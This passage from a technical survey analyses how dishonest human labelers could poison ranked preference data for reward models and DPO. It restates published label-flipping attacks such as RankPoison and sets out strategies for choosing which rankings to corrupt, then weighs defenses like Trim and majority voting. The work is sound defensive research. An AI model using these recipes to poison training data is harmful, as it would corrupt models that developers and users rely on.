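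Wu and colleagues also tested their defense on rankings whose errors weren't planted. A reward model ranked responses that the chatbot, Qwen3-8B, had just written, and the chatbot trained on those rankings. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's answers with the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. It preferred the chatbot's answer 23.8% of the time after ordinary training on lists of four, and 28.9% with the defense at ρ = 0.05. The defense also raised the rate for training on pairs, from 25.0% to 27.7%, so the benefit isn't specific to rankings.

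The paper's convergence proofs show how quickly training reaches the minimum of the robust loss, assuming a chatbot whose scores are linear in fixed features. They don't bound how far that minimum is from the scores that honest rankings would produce.

### Other tests with corrupted labels

Noise tests on UltraFeedback usually flip individual pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, uses a version with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt and swaps the labels in each pair independently with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. This resembles careless labeling of separate comparisons more than a dishonest ranking.

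The nearest test with longer lists comes from robotics. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes LiRE, a method that builds a ranked list of short robot recordings by asking a labeler for one comparison at a time. It inserts each new recording by binary search, comparing it first with the middle of the list and then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in. The training code then takes every pair from the finished list, which gives about 11 pairs for each comparison the labeler made.

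A single false answer can therefore corrupt several pairs. Suppose the new recording is better than all seven already in the list, but the first answer places it below the fourth. Even if every later answer is honest, the recording can rise only to fifth place, wrongly ranked below four others. The same false answer would corrupt only one pair in an isolated comparison.

The experiment compared LiRE with training on independent pairs, flipping each answer with a probability of up to 30%. LiRE's performance fell less as the noise increased. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30% of the answers flipped than independent pairs did with none flipped. LiRE's additional correct pairs seem to have outweighed its additional incorrect ones, at least when the errors were random and favored no particular recording.

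Both sides of that test used a pairwise loss, so it compares ways of collecting data. The pairwise loss beat Plackett–Luce on most tasks in a separate comparison in the paper, which was not part of the noise test. No published experiment appears to have trained the all-pairs loss and the Plackett–Luce loss on the same deliberately corrupted rankings. UltraFeedback would suit such an experiment well because it already has four responses per prompt, and adding burials would test the predicted asymmetry directly.

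## Published label-flipping attacks, restated in rankings

Papers on preference-data attacks report the attacker's budget in pairs. In the studies below, the attacker flips selected comparisons one at a time, and none of the experiments used rankings of more than two responses for training. The UltraFeedback experiment by Wu and colleagues used longer rankings, but its corruption wasn't aimed at any particular outcome. We therefore have to convert a published figure such as "0.3% of the data" before comparing it with a number of dishonest rankings.

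### Two attacks from 2024

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants the reward model to score one response above or below all others. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't edit the responses. In the simplest version of the attack, an attacker promoting a target response finds comparisons whose losing response resembles it and flips the closest matches first.

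The researchers tried this on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of judgments about which answer is less harmful, with a reward model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B. The target was the response that an uncorrupted reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 if the dataset has 30,000 comparisons, gave a 100% success rate, meaning the target scored at least as high as another response from the data. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. The researchers also trained chatbots on corrupted reward models, with a randomly chosen target. The chatbot picked the target less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

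The 0.3% result is an extreme case. It comes from a single run, and Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute it largely to the dataset, in which the same answers appear in many comparisons. The attack was weaker on simulated robots, where flipping 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time on one task and just over half the time on two others.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, went after a general habit instead of a single response. Their attack, RankPoison, makes a chatbot write longer answers, which costs more when customers pay by length. It chooses its flips in three steps:

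- Find the comparisons in which the longer answer lost.
- Keep those whose flip would change an uncorrupted reward model's loss the least. That change equals the score difference, so these are near-ties.
- Flip the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

RankPoison raised the chatbot's average answer length from 63 tokens (word fragments) to 86, and its answers were longer than the uncorrupted chatbot's on 73% of prompts. A control attack flipped the same number of labels, picked at random from the comparisons in which the longer answer had lost. The control raised the average to only 74 tokens and produced longer answers on 57% of prompts, so choosing the labels carefully roughly doubled the added length. As a side effect, the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% under RankPoison and to 13.7% under the control.

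In a second version, the attackers flipped only comparisons whose prompts began with "How". The chatbot then wrote longer answers to 70% of such prompts and to 54% of the others. Despite its name, RankPoison works only on pairs and uses the ordinary pairwise loss.

### What later work found

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips would produce a given corrupted reward model. Each flip shifts a linear reward model's gradient by a constant amount, so two sets of flips with the same total shift produce the same reward model, and an attacker can look for the smaller set. The search is easiest when comparisons far outnumber features, because many sets then have the same total shift. In simulations, the search began to reduce the number of flips at about five comparisons per feature.

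Kusaka and colleagues then took RankPoison's 5% of flips and looked for smaller sets of flips to replace them. They needed 8–13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20–30% fewer on HH-RLHF, a larger dataset from Anthropic, lowering the poison rate to 4.3–4.6% and 3.5–4.0%. The reduced attack was also weaker on HH-RLHF, where answers from the smallest of three chatbots grew by 27% instead of 55%. The method saved no flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where the models had more features than there were training comparisons. RankPoison therefore used somewhat more flips than necessary, but this method didn't bring the poison rate anywhere near 0.3%.

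Yang and colleagues used the same constant shifts in their May 2026 attack on DPO, but their experiments test how well algorithms find flips more than how much damage the flips do. In one experiment, they picked seven of 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, computed the combined effect of flipping them, and gave two algorithms only that total. Both algorithms found all seven flips, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about 0.0001 seconds. In a larger test with ten planted flips among 401 comparisons, the faster algorithm made more mistakes when many comparisons had similar features.

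The researchers planted the poison at rates of 14% and 2.5%, so those rates don't show how many flips a harmful goal would need. The paper gives conditions under which no attack within a given number of flips can succeed. Roughly, the target must be further away than that many flips could push the gradient.

### Whether the pairs began as rankings

The Stanford dataset's pairs were derived from Reddit, and HH-RLHF's came from people choosing between two answers. The origin of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, which both 2024 attacks used, is less clear. Kusaka and colleagues cite *BeaverTails* (2023) as the dataset's source, and that paper describes labelers ranking the responses to each prompt. In the smaller BeaverTails release, 75.3% of prompts had three responses, 20.7% had six and the rest had more.

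The release has 30,207 responses and 30,144 comparisons, which suggests that labelers ranked three responses at a time. A ranking of three produces three pairs, or one comparison per response. A full ranking of six would produce 15 pairs, so the total would be much higher. However, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes the labelers as comparing two responses to the same prompt.

If the comparisons did come from rankings of three responses, the 90 flips in the most extreme attack would take at least 30 fully reversed rankings, or at least 45 that only moved the worst response to first place. But both 2024 attacks could flip any pair without keeping the rankings valid, so their corrupted data could contain loops that no labeler could have submitted by ranking.

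Honest disagreement about this kind of data also makes an attack somewhat harder to detect. In the larger BeaverTails release, labelers agreed on which response was less harmful only 60.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for OpenAI's labelers. By the earlier formula, flipping a given share of a labeler's pairs lowers their agreement with colleagues less than half as much at the 60.9% rate as at the 72.6% rate.

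### Converting the rates

To flip a share f of all pairs, an attacker has to reverse a share f of the rankings. A bottom-to-top promotion flips only 2/K of a ranking's pairs, so the required share of rankings becomes

f ÷ (2/K) = fK/2

Suppose a dataset has 33,000 rankings, about as many as InstructGPT's, and each ranks nine responses. The dataset then contains 1,188,000 pairs. Flipping 0.3% of them, or 3,564 pairs, takes 99 reversals or about 446 promotions. The table also covers other kinds of dishonest ranking and the 5% rate that RankPoison used.

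| What each dishonest ranking does | Flips per ranking | Rankings needed for 0.3% of pairs | Rankings needed for 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the order | 36 | 99 (0.3%) | 1,650 (5%) |
| Sorts by a trait unrelated to quality | 18 on average | 198 (0.6%) | 3,300 (10%) |
| Promotes the worst response | 8 | 446 (1.35%) | 7,425 (22.5%) |
| Swaps four separate pairs of neighbors | 4 | 891 (2.7%) | 14,850 (45%) |
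| Swaps one pair of neighbors | 1 | 3,564 (10.8%) | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because 5% of the pairs is 1.8 flips per ranking, so one swap in every ranking wouldn't be enough.

One labeler in a team of 40 would handle 825 of these rankings. To make 446 promotions, they would have to corrupt more than half of their rankings. That would flip 12% of their pairs and lower their agreement with colleagues from about 73% to 67%. By the standard used for InstructGPT, a developer would need to repeat about 70 of the labeler's rankings to notice. This labeler could not reach a rate of 5%, since they supply only 2.5% of the pairs.

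### What bundling does to an attack

This conversion only counts flips, treating them all as equally useful. The published attacks search the whole dataset for the most useful pairs, but the flips from one corrupted ranking all involve the same prompt, and some may not help the attacker.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker wants to promote one kind of response, as in the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues, and each corrupted ranking has one such response in last place. A promotion and a reversal both give that response eight wins, and the reversal's other 28 flips only reorder the other responses. The 99 reversals therefore contain 792 flips in the target's favor, the same number as 99 promotions. An attacker who needs 3,564 such flips has to corrupt 446 rankings with either method, so 446 is the more realistic figure for this goal.

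Even 446 may be too low. The attacker needs a similar response on that many prompts, and the original result depended on answers that recurred throughout the dataset. Varied customer requests probably produce fewer repeated answers.

Splitting a ranking into pairs also creates some repetition, though, because promoting one response reverses all eight comparisons that involve it. If the attacker cares about only one prompt, and the response doesn't appear elsewhere in the data, one dishonest ranking can remove all the evidence against that response.

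RankPoison is harder to carry out through rankings, because it flips near-ties while a promotion flips the pairs with the largest score differences. Take four responses whose honest order is A > B > C > D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and lengths of 60, 50, 150 and 70 words. Moving C above B flips one pair, with a score difference of 1 and a length difference of 100 words, which is the kind of pair RankPoison selects. Sorting the whole list by length gives C > D > A > B and flips four pairs. All four flips favor the longer response, so they all help the attack. But one of them puts D above A, although D scores 3 points lower and is only 10 words longer. RankPoison would probably not have flipped that pair, because doing so causes a lot of visible harm for very little extra length.

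An attacker who flips only near-ties is mostly limited to swapping neighbors in the ranking, and so loses nearly all the benefit of long lists. Sorting by length instead yields about 18 flips from each ranking of nine, but the attacker doesn't individually select most of them. The control attack in the RankPoison experiment, which also favored longer answers without further selection, added about half as much length as RankPoison did, which suggests roughly how much is lost without selection. An attacker who sorts by length might do somewhat better than the control, since they can still choose which prompts to corrupt.

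Attacks that depend on the prompt suit rankings better because all the pairs in a ranking share one prompt. A labeler who wants longer answers only to questions that begin with "How" can rank dishonestly on those prompts and honestly on the rest.

Bundling therefore lets an attacker flip more pairs with each dishonest judgment, but the flips are less well targeted. An attacker who labels pairs separately needs 3,564 dishonest judgments to flip 0.3% of this dataset, while one who promotes responses in rankings of nine needs an eighth as many. If the flips from rankings were only half as effective, the second attacker would still need only a quarter as many dishonest judgments as the first. But they would have to flip twice the share of the data, which is the more important limit for a labeler with a fixed share of the work.

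A more careful attacker could regain some of the lost precision by searching over whole rankings. There are 64 ways to move a single response within a list of nine. Under the summed all-pairs loss with a linear reward, each move shifts the gradient by a constant amount, so the search by Yang and colleagues could treat each move as one item and select at most one per ranking. None of the attacks described here does this. In the same setting, Kusaka and colleagues' method gives a lower limit on the number of dishonest rankings. A goal that needs at least 3,600 flips needs at least 100 dishonest rankings of nine, and usually more, because the smallest set of flips is unlikely to consist of complete reversals.

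### A defense with a budget in flips

In October 2026, the three researchers behind the May attack published a defense for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The defense calculates in advance how far flipping each comparison would shift the gradient, without trying to identify which labels were flipped. The shift depends on how different the two responses' features are, not on which one won. The developer chooses the largest number of flips to guard against. One method, Trim, deletes that many comparisons, starting with those that could shift the gradient most. Another, Soft-Trim, keeps them but gives them less weight.

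The guarantee covers every possible set of flips within the budget, assuming that the chatbot's preferences are linear in fixed features and its parameters are bounded. It limits how far the gradient can move from its uncorrupted value, with one term for the clean data lost and another for the flips that remain. It therefore also covers groups of flips that come from a single corrupted ranking, as long as the chatbot trains on the implied pairs with equal weight.

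But the budget has to count flipped pairs. A developer who expects up to 100 dishonest rankings of nine responses must set it at 3,600, because each ranking could be fully reversed, which flips 36 pairs. With a budget of 100, three full reversals would void the guarantee. The budget is easier to state as a share. If all rankings have the same length, guarding against 1% of them means trimming 1% of the pairs. The May paper's conditions for ruling out an attack altogether convert the same way.

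The guarantee may be looser than necessary for rankings, since it also covers sets of flips that no ranking could produce. Trimming ignores which response won each comparison, so it avoids the selection bias that comes from keeping only neighbors. But it could still leave part of a bundle behind. If it deletes six of a promoted response's eight pairs, the other two still place that response above two better ones.

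#### Performance at different poison rates

The main experiment flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset. The next table shows how far each trained policy's preferences among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a policy trained on uncorrupted data. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. Regularization here means a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters.

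| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularization only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim with regularization | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim with regularization | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

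Trim works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it deletes. Against the targeted flips, which came from the May attack, Trim alone was worse than no defense. It deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, and most of the pairs it deleted had not been flipped. Regularization accounted for most of the improvement in that case, and trimming added a little more.

The paper acknowledges that a 30% poison rate is a stress test. With rankings of nine, promotions alone cannot reach that rate, because promoting one response in every ranking flips only 22% of the pairs.

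The researchers also tried lower rates on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using the same kind of targeted attack. One was a version of UltraFeedback that keeps only two of the four responses to each prompt, so this test didn't use longer rankings either. With 20% or 30% of the pairs flipped, both regularized versions of the defense beat no defense on all three datasets. With 5% flipped, they were worse on all three. On the Stanford data, for example, the divergence was 0.015 without a defense and 0.030 with either version. (These figures compare only two responses per prompt, so they aren't on the same scale as the table.)

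Choosing the wrong budget mattered less in practice than the guarantee suggests. In a test on the Stanford data with 20% of the pairs flipped, Trim's assumed budget ranged from 0% to 32%. With regularization, the divergence stayed between 0.036 and 0.039, compared with 0.074 with no defense. Without regularization, a larger budget made the result worse, even when it was high enough for the guarantee to apply.

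One dishonest labeler in 40 can flip at most 2.5% of the pairs. For a developer worried about that case, these results are a reason not to use the defense routinely. Such a labeler could still do harm that the experiments missed, because they measure only the average change over many prompts.

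## Several rankings of the same responses, some from corrupt voters

A developer who has only one ranking of a prompt's responses has nothing to compare it with. If several people rank the same responses, the honest labelers can outvote a corrupt one, but whether they do depends on how the training code combines the rankings. The simplest method, pooling all the pairs the rankings imply, can let one dishonest labeler overrule two honest ones.

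### Two honest labelers and one corrupt one

Suppose two labelers submit A > B > C > D, and a corrupt labeler moves A to last place by submitting B > C > D > A. The three rankings imply 18 pairs, and the corrupt labeler has flipped three of them.

| Source of the wins | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest rankings | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupt ranking | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

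B has the most wins, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. This assumes that each response has its own free score, rather than one that a network computes from the text. The numerical solution puts B's score 0.44 above A's, which gives B a 61% chance of beating A, although two of the three labelers preferred A.

The Plackett–Luce fit is worse here. It puts B 0.85 points above A, which gives B a 70% chance of beating A. This agrees with the earlier finding that the Plackett–Luce loss is more vulnerable to burials.

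Taking a majority vote on each pair before training keeps all three flipped pairs out of the training data. A beats B, C and D by two votes to one, and all three labelers agree on the order of B, C and D, so the majority ranking is A > B > C > D.

### Why pooling gives one ranking so much influence

Pooled pairs act like a Borda count, one of three standard rules for combining rankings:

- The Borda rule orders responses by their average place.
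- The Copeland rule takes a majority vote on every pair and orders responses by pairs won minus pairs lost.
- The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the submitted rankings.

Han and Xu show that the all-pairs fit gives each response an expected place equal to its average place in the data. When everyone ranks the same responses, a higher score always means a better expected place, so the fit orders the responses by average place. This is the same as ordering them by total wins, as the Borda count does.

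In the example, Borda gives B > A > C > D. The Copeland scores are 3 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D, so A stays first. Kemeny also returns A > B > C > D. The total distance from this order to the three rankings is 3, compared with 4 for the Borda order.

Under Borda, one ranking of K responses can change a response's total by up to K−1 wins. Suppose every honest labeler ranks A first and B second. Each honest ranking gives A a lead of one win over B, while a corrupt ranking with B first and A last gives B a lead of K−1. B ranks first overall once the corrupt share of the rankings exceeds 1/K, which is 25% for four responses and about 11% for nine. With nine responses, one attacker can overrule seven honest labelers and tie with eight.

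Under a majority vote, each ranking counts once per pair, however far apart it places the two responses. If the honest labelers all agree on a pair, an attacker needs more than half of the votes to reverse it.

That protection weakens when honest labelers disagree. If a share h of them prefer A to B and every corrupt labeler prefers B, A keeps its majority on average only while

corrupt share < 1 − 1/(2h)

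The limit is 47% if 95% of honest labelers prefer A, but only 17% if 60% do. When honest labelers are almost evenly split, a single vote can decide the pair.

Majority voting also discards information. A 2–1 vote and a unanimous vote each become one training pair, so the reward model can't learn that the unanimous preference is stronger. Majority preferences can also form a loop. If three honest labelers submit A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A developer who wants a single ranking needs a rule for breaking these loops.

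### OpenAssistant's merged rankings

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used such a rule. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, written and rated by more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers also ranked replies to the same message, and the final settings required three rankings. The researchers merged the rankings because they considered individual preferences too variable to rely on.

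The merging rule is a variant of Tideman's method, also known as ranked pairs. It works as follows:

- For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers preferred each one.
- Sort the winning preferences from strongest to weakest.
- Accept them in that order, skipping any preference that would complete a loop with those already accepted.
- Read the final ranking off the accepted preferences.

Kilcher and colleagues illustrate the method with two votes for A > B > C and one for B > A > C. It accepts A over C before A over B, because all three voters prefer A to C and only two prefer A to B.

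In the three-labeler example above, the method first accepts the unanimous preferences among B, C and D. It then accepts A over each of them, since none of these preferences completes a loop, and returns A > B > C > D. If three labelers produce a loop of three responses, every preference in it has a 2–1 majority. The code's tie-breaking order then determines which preference the method skips, and a corrupt labeler who can predict that order could exploit it.

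The training code split the merged ranking into all its pairs and used the averaged Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI had done. Because the rankings were merged first, the code received only the consensus. If it had split each volunteer's ranking separately and pooled the pairs, the learned ranking for each prompt would have followed the Borda order instead.

The choice between pooling and majority voting can change the winner only when a message has three or more replies. With two replies, each ranking is a single vote, so both methods pick the same winner. The final settings allowed at most two replies per message, although the settings had changed during data collection.

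Kilcher and colleagues did not test the merging rule against deliberate corruption, and an open platform has weaknesses that no voting rule removes. A few very active users supplied much of the data. Someone with two accounts could also supply two of a message's three rankings and win every vote. Users had a mild incentive to do this, because they earned points when others ranked their replies highly.

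The project had moderators and a "Trollboard" that listed users whose contributions had attracted reports, negative labels and down-votes. This is a good way to find people who write spam, but it would probably miss someone who wrote ordinary messages and ranked dishonestly, because other volunteers judged the messages, not the rankings.

### Corrupted pairs, voters and rankings

Research on robust ranking gives limits on how much corruption a method can tolerate, but the limits are stated in different units. In the three-labeler example, the attacker is one of three voters but has affected three of the six pairs of responses. A guarantee that allows 30% corruption would mean something different depending on whether it counts voters or pairs.

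#### Counting pairs

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) count a pair of items as corrupted if an attacker has altered its reported win rate. The attacker can also add or delete pairs. The honest data follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the main results assume unlimited comparisons of each honest pair, so that its win rate is exact.

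The true scores are provably recoverable exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, honest pairs outnumber corrupted ones among the pairs that connect the groups. An attacker who controls most of the pairs connecting two groups can shift one whole group relative to the other and leave no inconsistency.

In the paper's example, five items have weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and the data compare seven pairs. The attacker alters the three pairs that connect the first two items to the other three. The data then fit weights of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so the weakest item now outranks the strongest. Promoting a response in a single ranking works the same way, with that response as one group and the rest as the other.

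When the compared pairs are a random selection from a large set of items, the limit on corruption is about a quarter of each item's pairs. If the items are split into two equal groups, about half of each item's pairs compare it with an item in the other group. Corrupting half of those, or about a quarter of the item's pairs, is enough to tie the vote.

This way of counting can mark a pair as corrupted when only one of several rankings is corrupt. If one of three labelers buries A, all of A's pooled win rates change, so all three of A's pairs count as corrupted and the condition fails. After a majority vote, none of them is corrupted. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking the corruption that remains after voting than for describing the original rankings.

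#### Counting voters

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, count corrupt voters instead. Each voter can supply many comparisons. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Corrupt voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can work together.

The algorithm asks a random group of voters to compare one item with several others. For every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the answers, it adds up each voter's signed answers and compares the total with the group's median. If too many voters are far from the median for some combination, it removes those voters. After doing this for every item, it computes scores from the remaining votes. The test can catch voters whose individual answers look plausible but lean the same way.

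The method works for any corrupt share below half if there are enough items and enough voters per comparison. Datar and colleagues also proved that no method can succeed for all possible scores once half the voters are corrupt. The corrupt voters can vote exactly as honest voters would if the scores were different, so nobody can tell from the votes which half is honest.

With the thresholds used to prove the guarantee, the filter would start to remove voters only with more than 10^21 items, far more than in a reward-model prompt with nine responses. The researchers therefore loosened the thresholds for their experiments. In simulations with 200 items, a standard method did no better than a random ordering when about 30% of voters reversed their preferences. The new method did better against all four attacks tested.

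They also used the 5,000 sushi rankings mentioned earlier, turning each ranking of ten kinds into 45 votes. The method's scores had lower error for most attacks and levels of corruption, but the order of the items improved only slightly, partly because several kinds of sushi were almost equally popular.

#### Counting whole rankings

*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) studies the closest match to a corrupt labeler who submits one ranking. It defines a breakdown function as the smallest share of rankings an attacker must replace to move the consensus by a chosen Kendall distance. The attacker can choose any replacements.

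The share of corrupt rankings that can be tolerated depends on how much the honest rankings agree. An attacker must change a large share to move the Kemeny ranking if nearly all the honest rankings are identical, but a tiny change can reverse it completely if they are spread almost evenly over all possible orders. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the rankings flips more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. Majority-based rules therefore aren't guaranteed to be safe whenever fewer than half of the rankings are corrupt.

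Goibert and colleagues suggest allowing ties in the consensus. Their algorithm merges neighboring items into a tie when the vote between them is within a set threshold of even, so an attacker gains nothing by tipping a near-tie. In tests with four items, this made the consensus much harder to move, with little loss of accuracy, when some items were nearly equal. If the threshold is too loose, everything ends up tied and the consensus carries no information.

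With three labelers, the closest possible vote is 2–1, so a cautious developer might keep only unanimous pairs. One corrupt labeler then can't add a wrong pair that both honest labelers reject, but can remove any correct pair by voting against it. In the example, only the three pairs among B, C and D would remain, so the training data would contain nothing about A.

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) compared the voting rules directly. Most of the paper concerns networks in which voters exchange information only with their neighbors, but this comparison used all the rankings in one place. Each of the 100 trials had 100 rankings of eight items. Honest rankings came from a Mallows model in which each additional pair flipped from the true order halves a ranking's probability. The researchers then replaced 30% of the rankings with either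 random orders or the exact reverse of the true order.

| Rule | Wrong pairs out of 28, random orders | Wrong pairs out of 28, reversed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |

Kemeny did best and Copeland second best under both kinds of corruption, but the gap between them is too small to matter. Both did better than Borda. Finding the Kemeny ranking is computationally hard in general, but with four responses a developer could check all 24 possible orders instantly.

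The error figures for reversed orders look too low for 30% corruption. Under this Mallows model, honest voters put two neighboring items in the right order two-thirds of the time. If 30% of all voters reverse them, only 47% of the votes are right, so Kemeny should usually get several pairs wrong. The reported error would fit a corrupt share of about 16%. The order of the three rules is still plausible, but developers shouldn't use these figures to decide how much corruption to tolerate.

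Reversal is also a weak test of Borda, because a reversed ranking puts the second-best item only one place above the best. Burying the best item can put the second-best seven places above it. With these honest rankings, the Borda winner would on average lose first place once about 8% of voters ranked the runner-up first and the winner last. Under majority voting, the winner would stay ahead of the runner-up until the corrupt share reached 25%.

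Copeland isn't better in every test. In a simulation on a network with 15 items, Le Caillec and colleagues measured the smallest share of reversed rankings that changed the consensus by at least one pair. With 500 voters, the share was 15.7% for Borda and 8.3% for Copeland. With 250 voters, it was 1.0% for Borda and 4.7% for Copeland. Some of Borda's better results may occur because an average place changes gradually, while a majority can change suddenly when a vote is close.

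### Knowing who supplied the data

Combining votes on one prompt uses only that prompt's rankings. A developer who also records who submitted each ranking can look for each labeler's habits across many prompts.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much this can help. In their setup, many sources, such as phone users, each supply a batch of k samples. A share ε of the sources is malicious and can submit anything. The goal is to estimate how often each outcome occurs among honest sources.

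If the samples are all mixed together, an attacker can shift the estimate by an amount proportional to ε, and more data doesn't reduce that shift. If the developer knows which samples came from the same source, and each source supplies a batch of k samples, the best possible error falls to about ε/√k. Ignoring constants, batches of 100 samples therefore reduce the attacker's influence by a factor of roughly ten.

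Suppose honest labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time, and 1% of labelers want to make longer answers look better. If these attackers choose the longer answer every time, they raise its share in the pooled data from 50% to 50.5%. But if each labeler makes 100 such choices and is checked separately, an honest labeler would rarely choose the longer answer more than 60 times, so one who chose it all 100 times would stand out. To stay below 60, each attacker could add only about ten extra choices of the longer answer, which would raise its overall share to only 50.1%.

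As batches grow, honest labelers' results scatter less, so corrupt labelers can deviate less without being detected. Qiao and Valiant proved a matching lower bound, so no method can achieve an error smaller than order ε/√k. If honest labelers differ by more than chance, their differences add an error that larger batches don't remove.

The proof assumes that the samples in an honest batch are independent, but the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses are not. The batch should therefore be everything one labeler submitted, with each ranking as one sample. The developer should also assign prompts at random, or an honest labeler who gets unusual prompts may look dishonest.

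The number of labelers is a bigger obstacle. Qiao and Valiant proved their main result for corrupt shares below 1 in 900, and their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a faster algorithm whose error comes close to the same limit. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), which names crowdsourcing as an application, reports that another estimator needs about n/ε² batches for n possible outcomes.

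For the 24 possible orders of four responses and a corrupt share of 2.5%, that formula gives about 38,000 labelers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A question with only two outcomes, such as whether the longer answer won, would still need about 3,200. OpenAssistant had enough volunteers for the simpler question, but OpenAI's team of 40 was far too small for the guarantee to apply. A small team can still use the underlying idea by comparing each labeler's habits with everyone else's.

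Tracking labelers helps even if every prompt has only one ranking, as long as the attacker behaves consistently. It does little against the attacker described earlier, who corrupts only five rankings on one narrow topic. Catching those five requires other people's rankings of the same responses.

### The cost of repeated rankings

If a developer can afford 33,000 rankings, collecting three per prompt covers 11,000 prompts instead of 33,000. The labels are more accurate, but the reward model trains on less varied data.

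Suppose one labeler in 40 is corrupt and always votes for the worse response in a pair. With one ranking per prompt, this person corrupts 2.5% of prompts. With three rankings per prompt, they rank responses for 7.5% of prompts but cast only one of the three votes on each pair. The next table shows how much the attack lowers the share of correct training pairs.

| Honest labelers who prefer the better response | Loss with one ranking per prompt | Loss with a majority of three |
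|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 95% | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 99% | 2.5 points | 0.15 points |

If every pair were equally hard to judge, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labelers would correspond to the 84% row. At that level of disagreement, majority voting removes only a small part of the damage, because the two honest labelers often split and the attacker's vote decides. Majority voting works far better on pairs where honest labelers nearly all agree, and promotions and burials mostly flip pairs of this kind.

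Random assignment also makes it rare for corrupt labelers to rank the same prompt. If two of the 40 labelers are corrupt, only about 42 of 11,000 prompts would go to both. But if labelers can choose their prompts, the two can both rank every prompt they care about and outvote the third labeler.

A developer could save money by collecting repeated rankings for only some prompts. This can reveal a labeler who cheats often, and the developer can then discard that labeler's other rankings. But each remaining prompt has only one ranking, so a majority vote can't correct it. If that ranking is corrupt and the developer doesn't discard it, all of its flipped pairs go into the training data.

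## One mixed dataset, five poison rates

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 rankings, each for a different prompt. Half rank four responses and half rank nine, so together they contain 5,000 × 6 + 5,000 × 36 = 210,000 pairs. Forty labelers each ranked 125 lists of four responses and 125 lists of nine. One of them was dishonest and corrupted 100 rankings.

The next table gives five poison rates for four versions of this attack. The target is the response that the honest ranking would have put last, and every version puts it first.

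| Unit | Nine-way, reversed | Nine-way, target promoted | Four-way, reversed | Four-way, target promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Rankings | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Implied pairs | 1.71% | 0.38% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| Loss weight, averaged within each ranking | 1% | 0.22% | 1% | 0.50% |
| Prompts on which the target ends up first | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All of these figures are correct, and the highest is 18 times the lowest. The share of flipped pairs varies by a factor of 12 even though the attacker always corrupts 1% of the rankings.

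Some rows are constant only because of how this example is set up. With 1,000 labelers who each ranked ten lists, the same 100 corrupted rankings could come from 1% of the labelers or from 10%. The last row changes if the target starts at a different rank. An attacker promoting the second-best response can swap the top two responses in 100 rankings. This flips only 0.05% of the pairs but still puts the target first on 1% of the prompts.

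### Which lists to corrupt

Nine-way rankings are half of the rankings but contain 86% of the pairs. If the developer pools all the pairs and weights them equally, an attacker has more effect per ranking by corrupting the nine-way ones. A hundred promotions flip 800 pairs in nine-way rankings and 300 in four-way rankings. A hundred reversals flip 3,600 and 600, respectively.

As in the InstructGPT example, averaging the loss within each ranking makes the short lists the better target for promotions. With this averaging, list length makes no difference for reversals.

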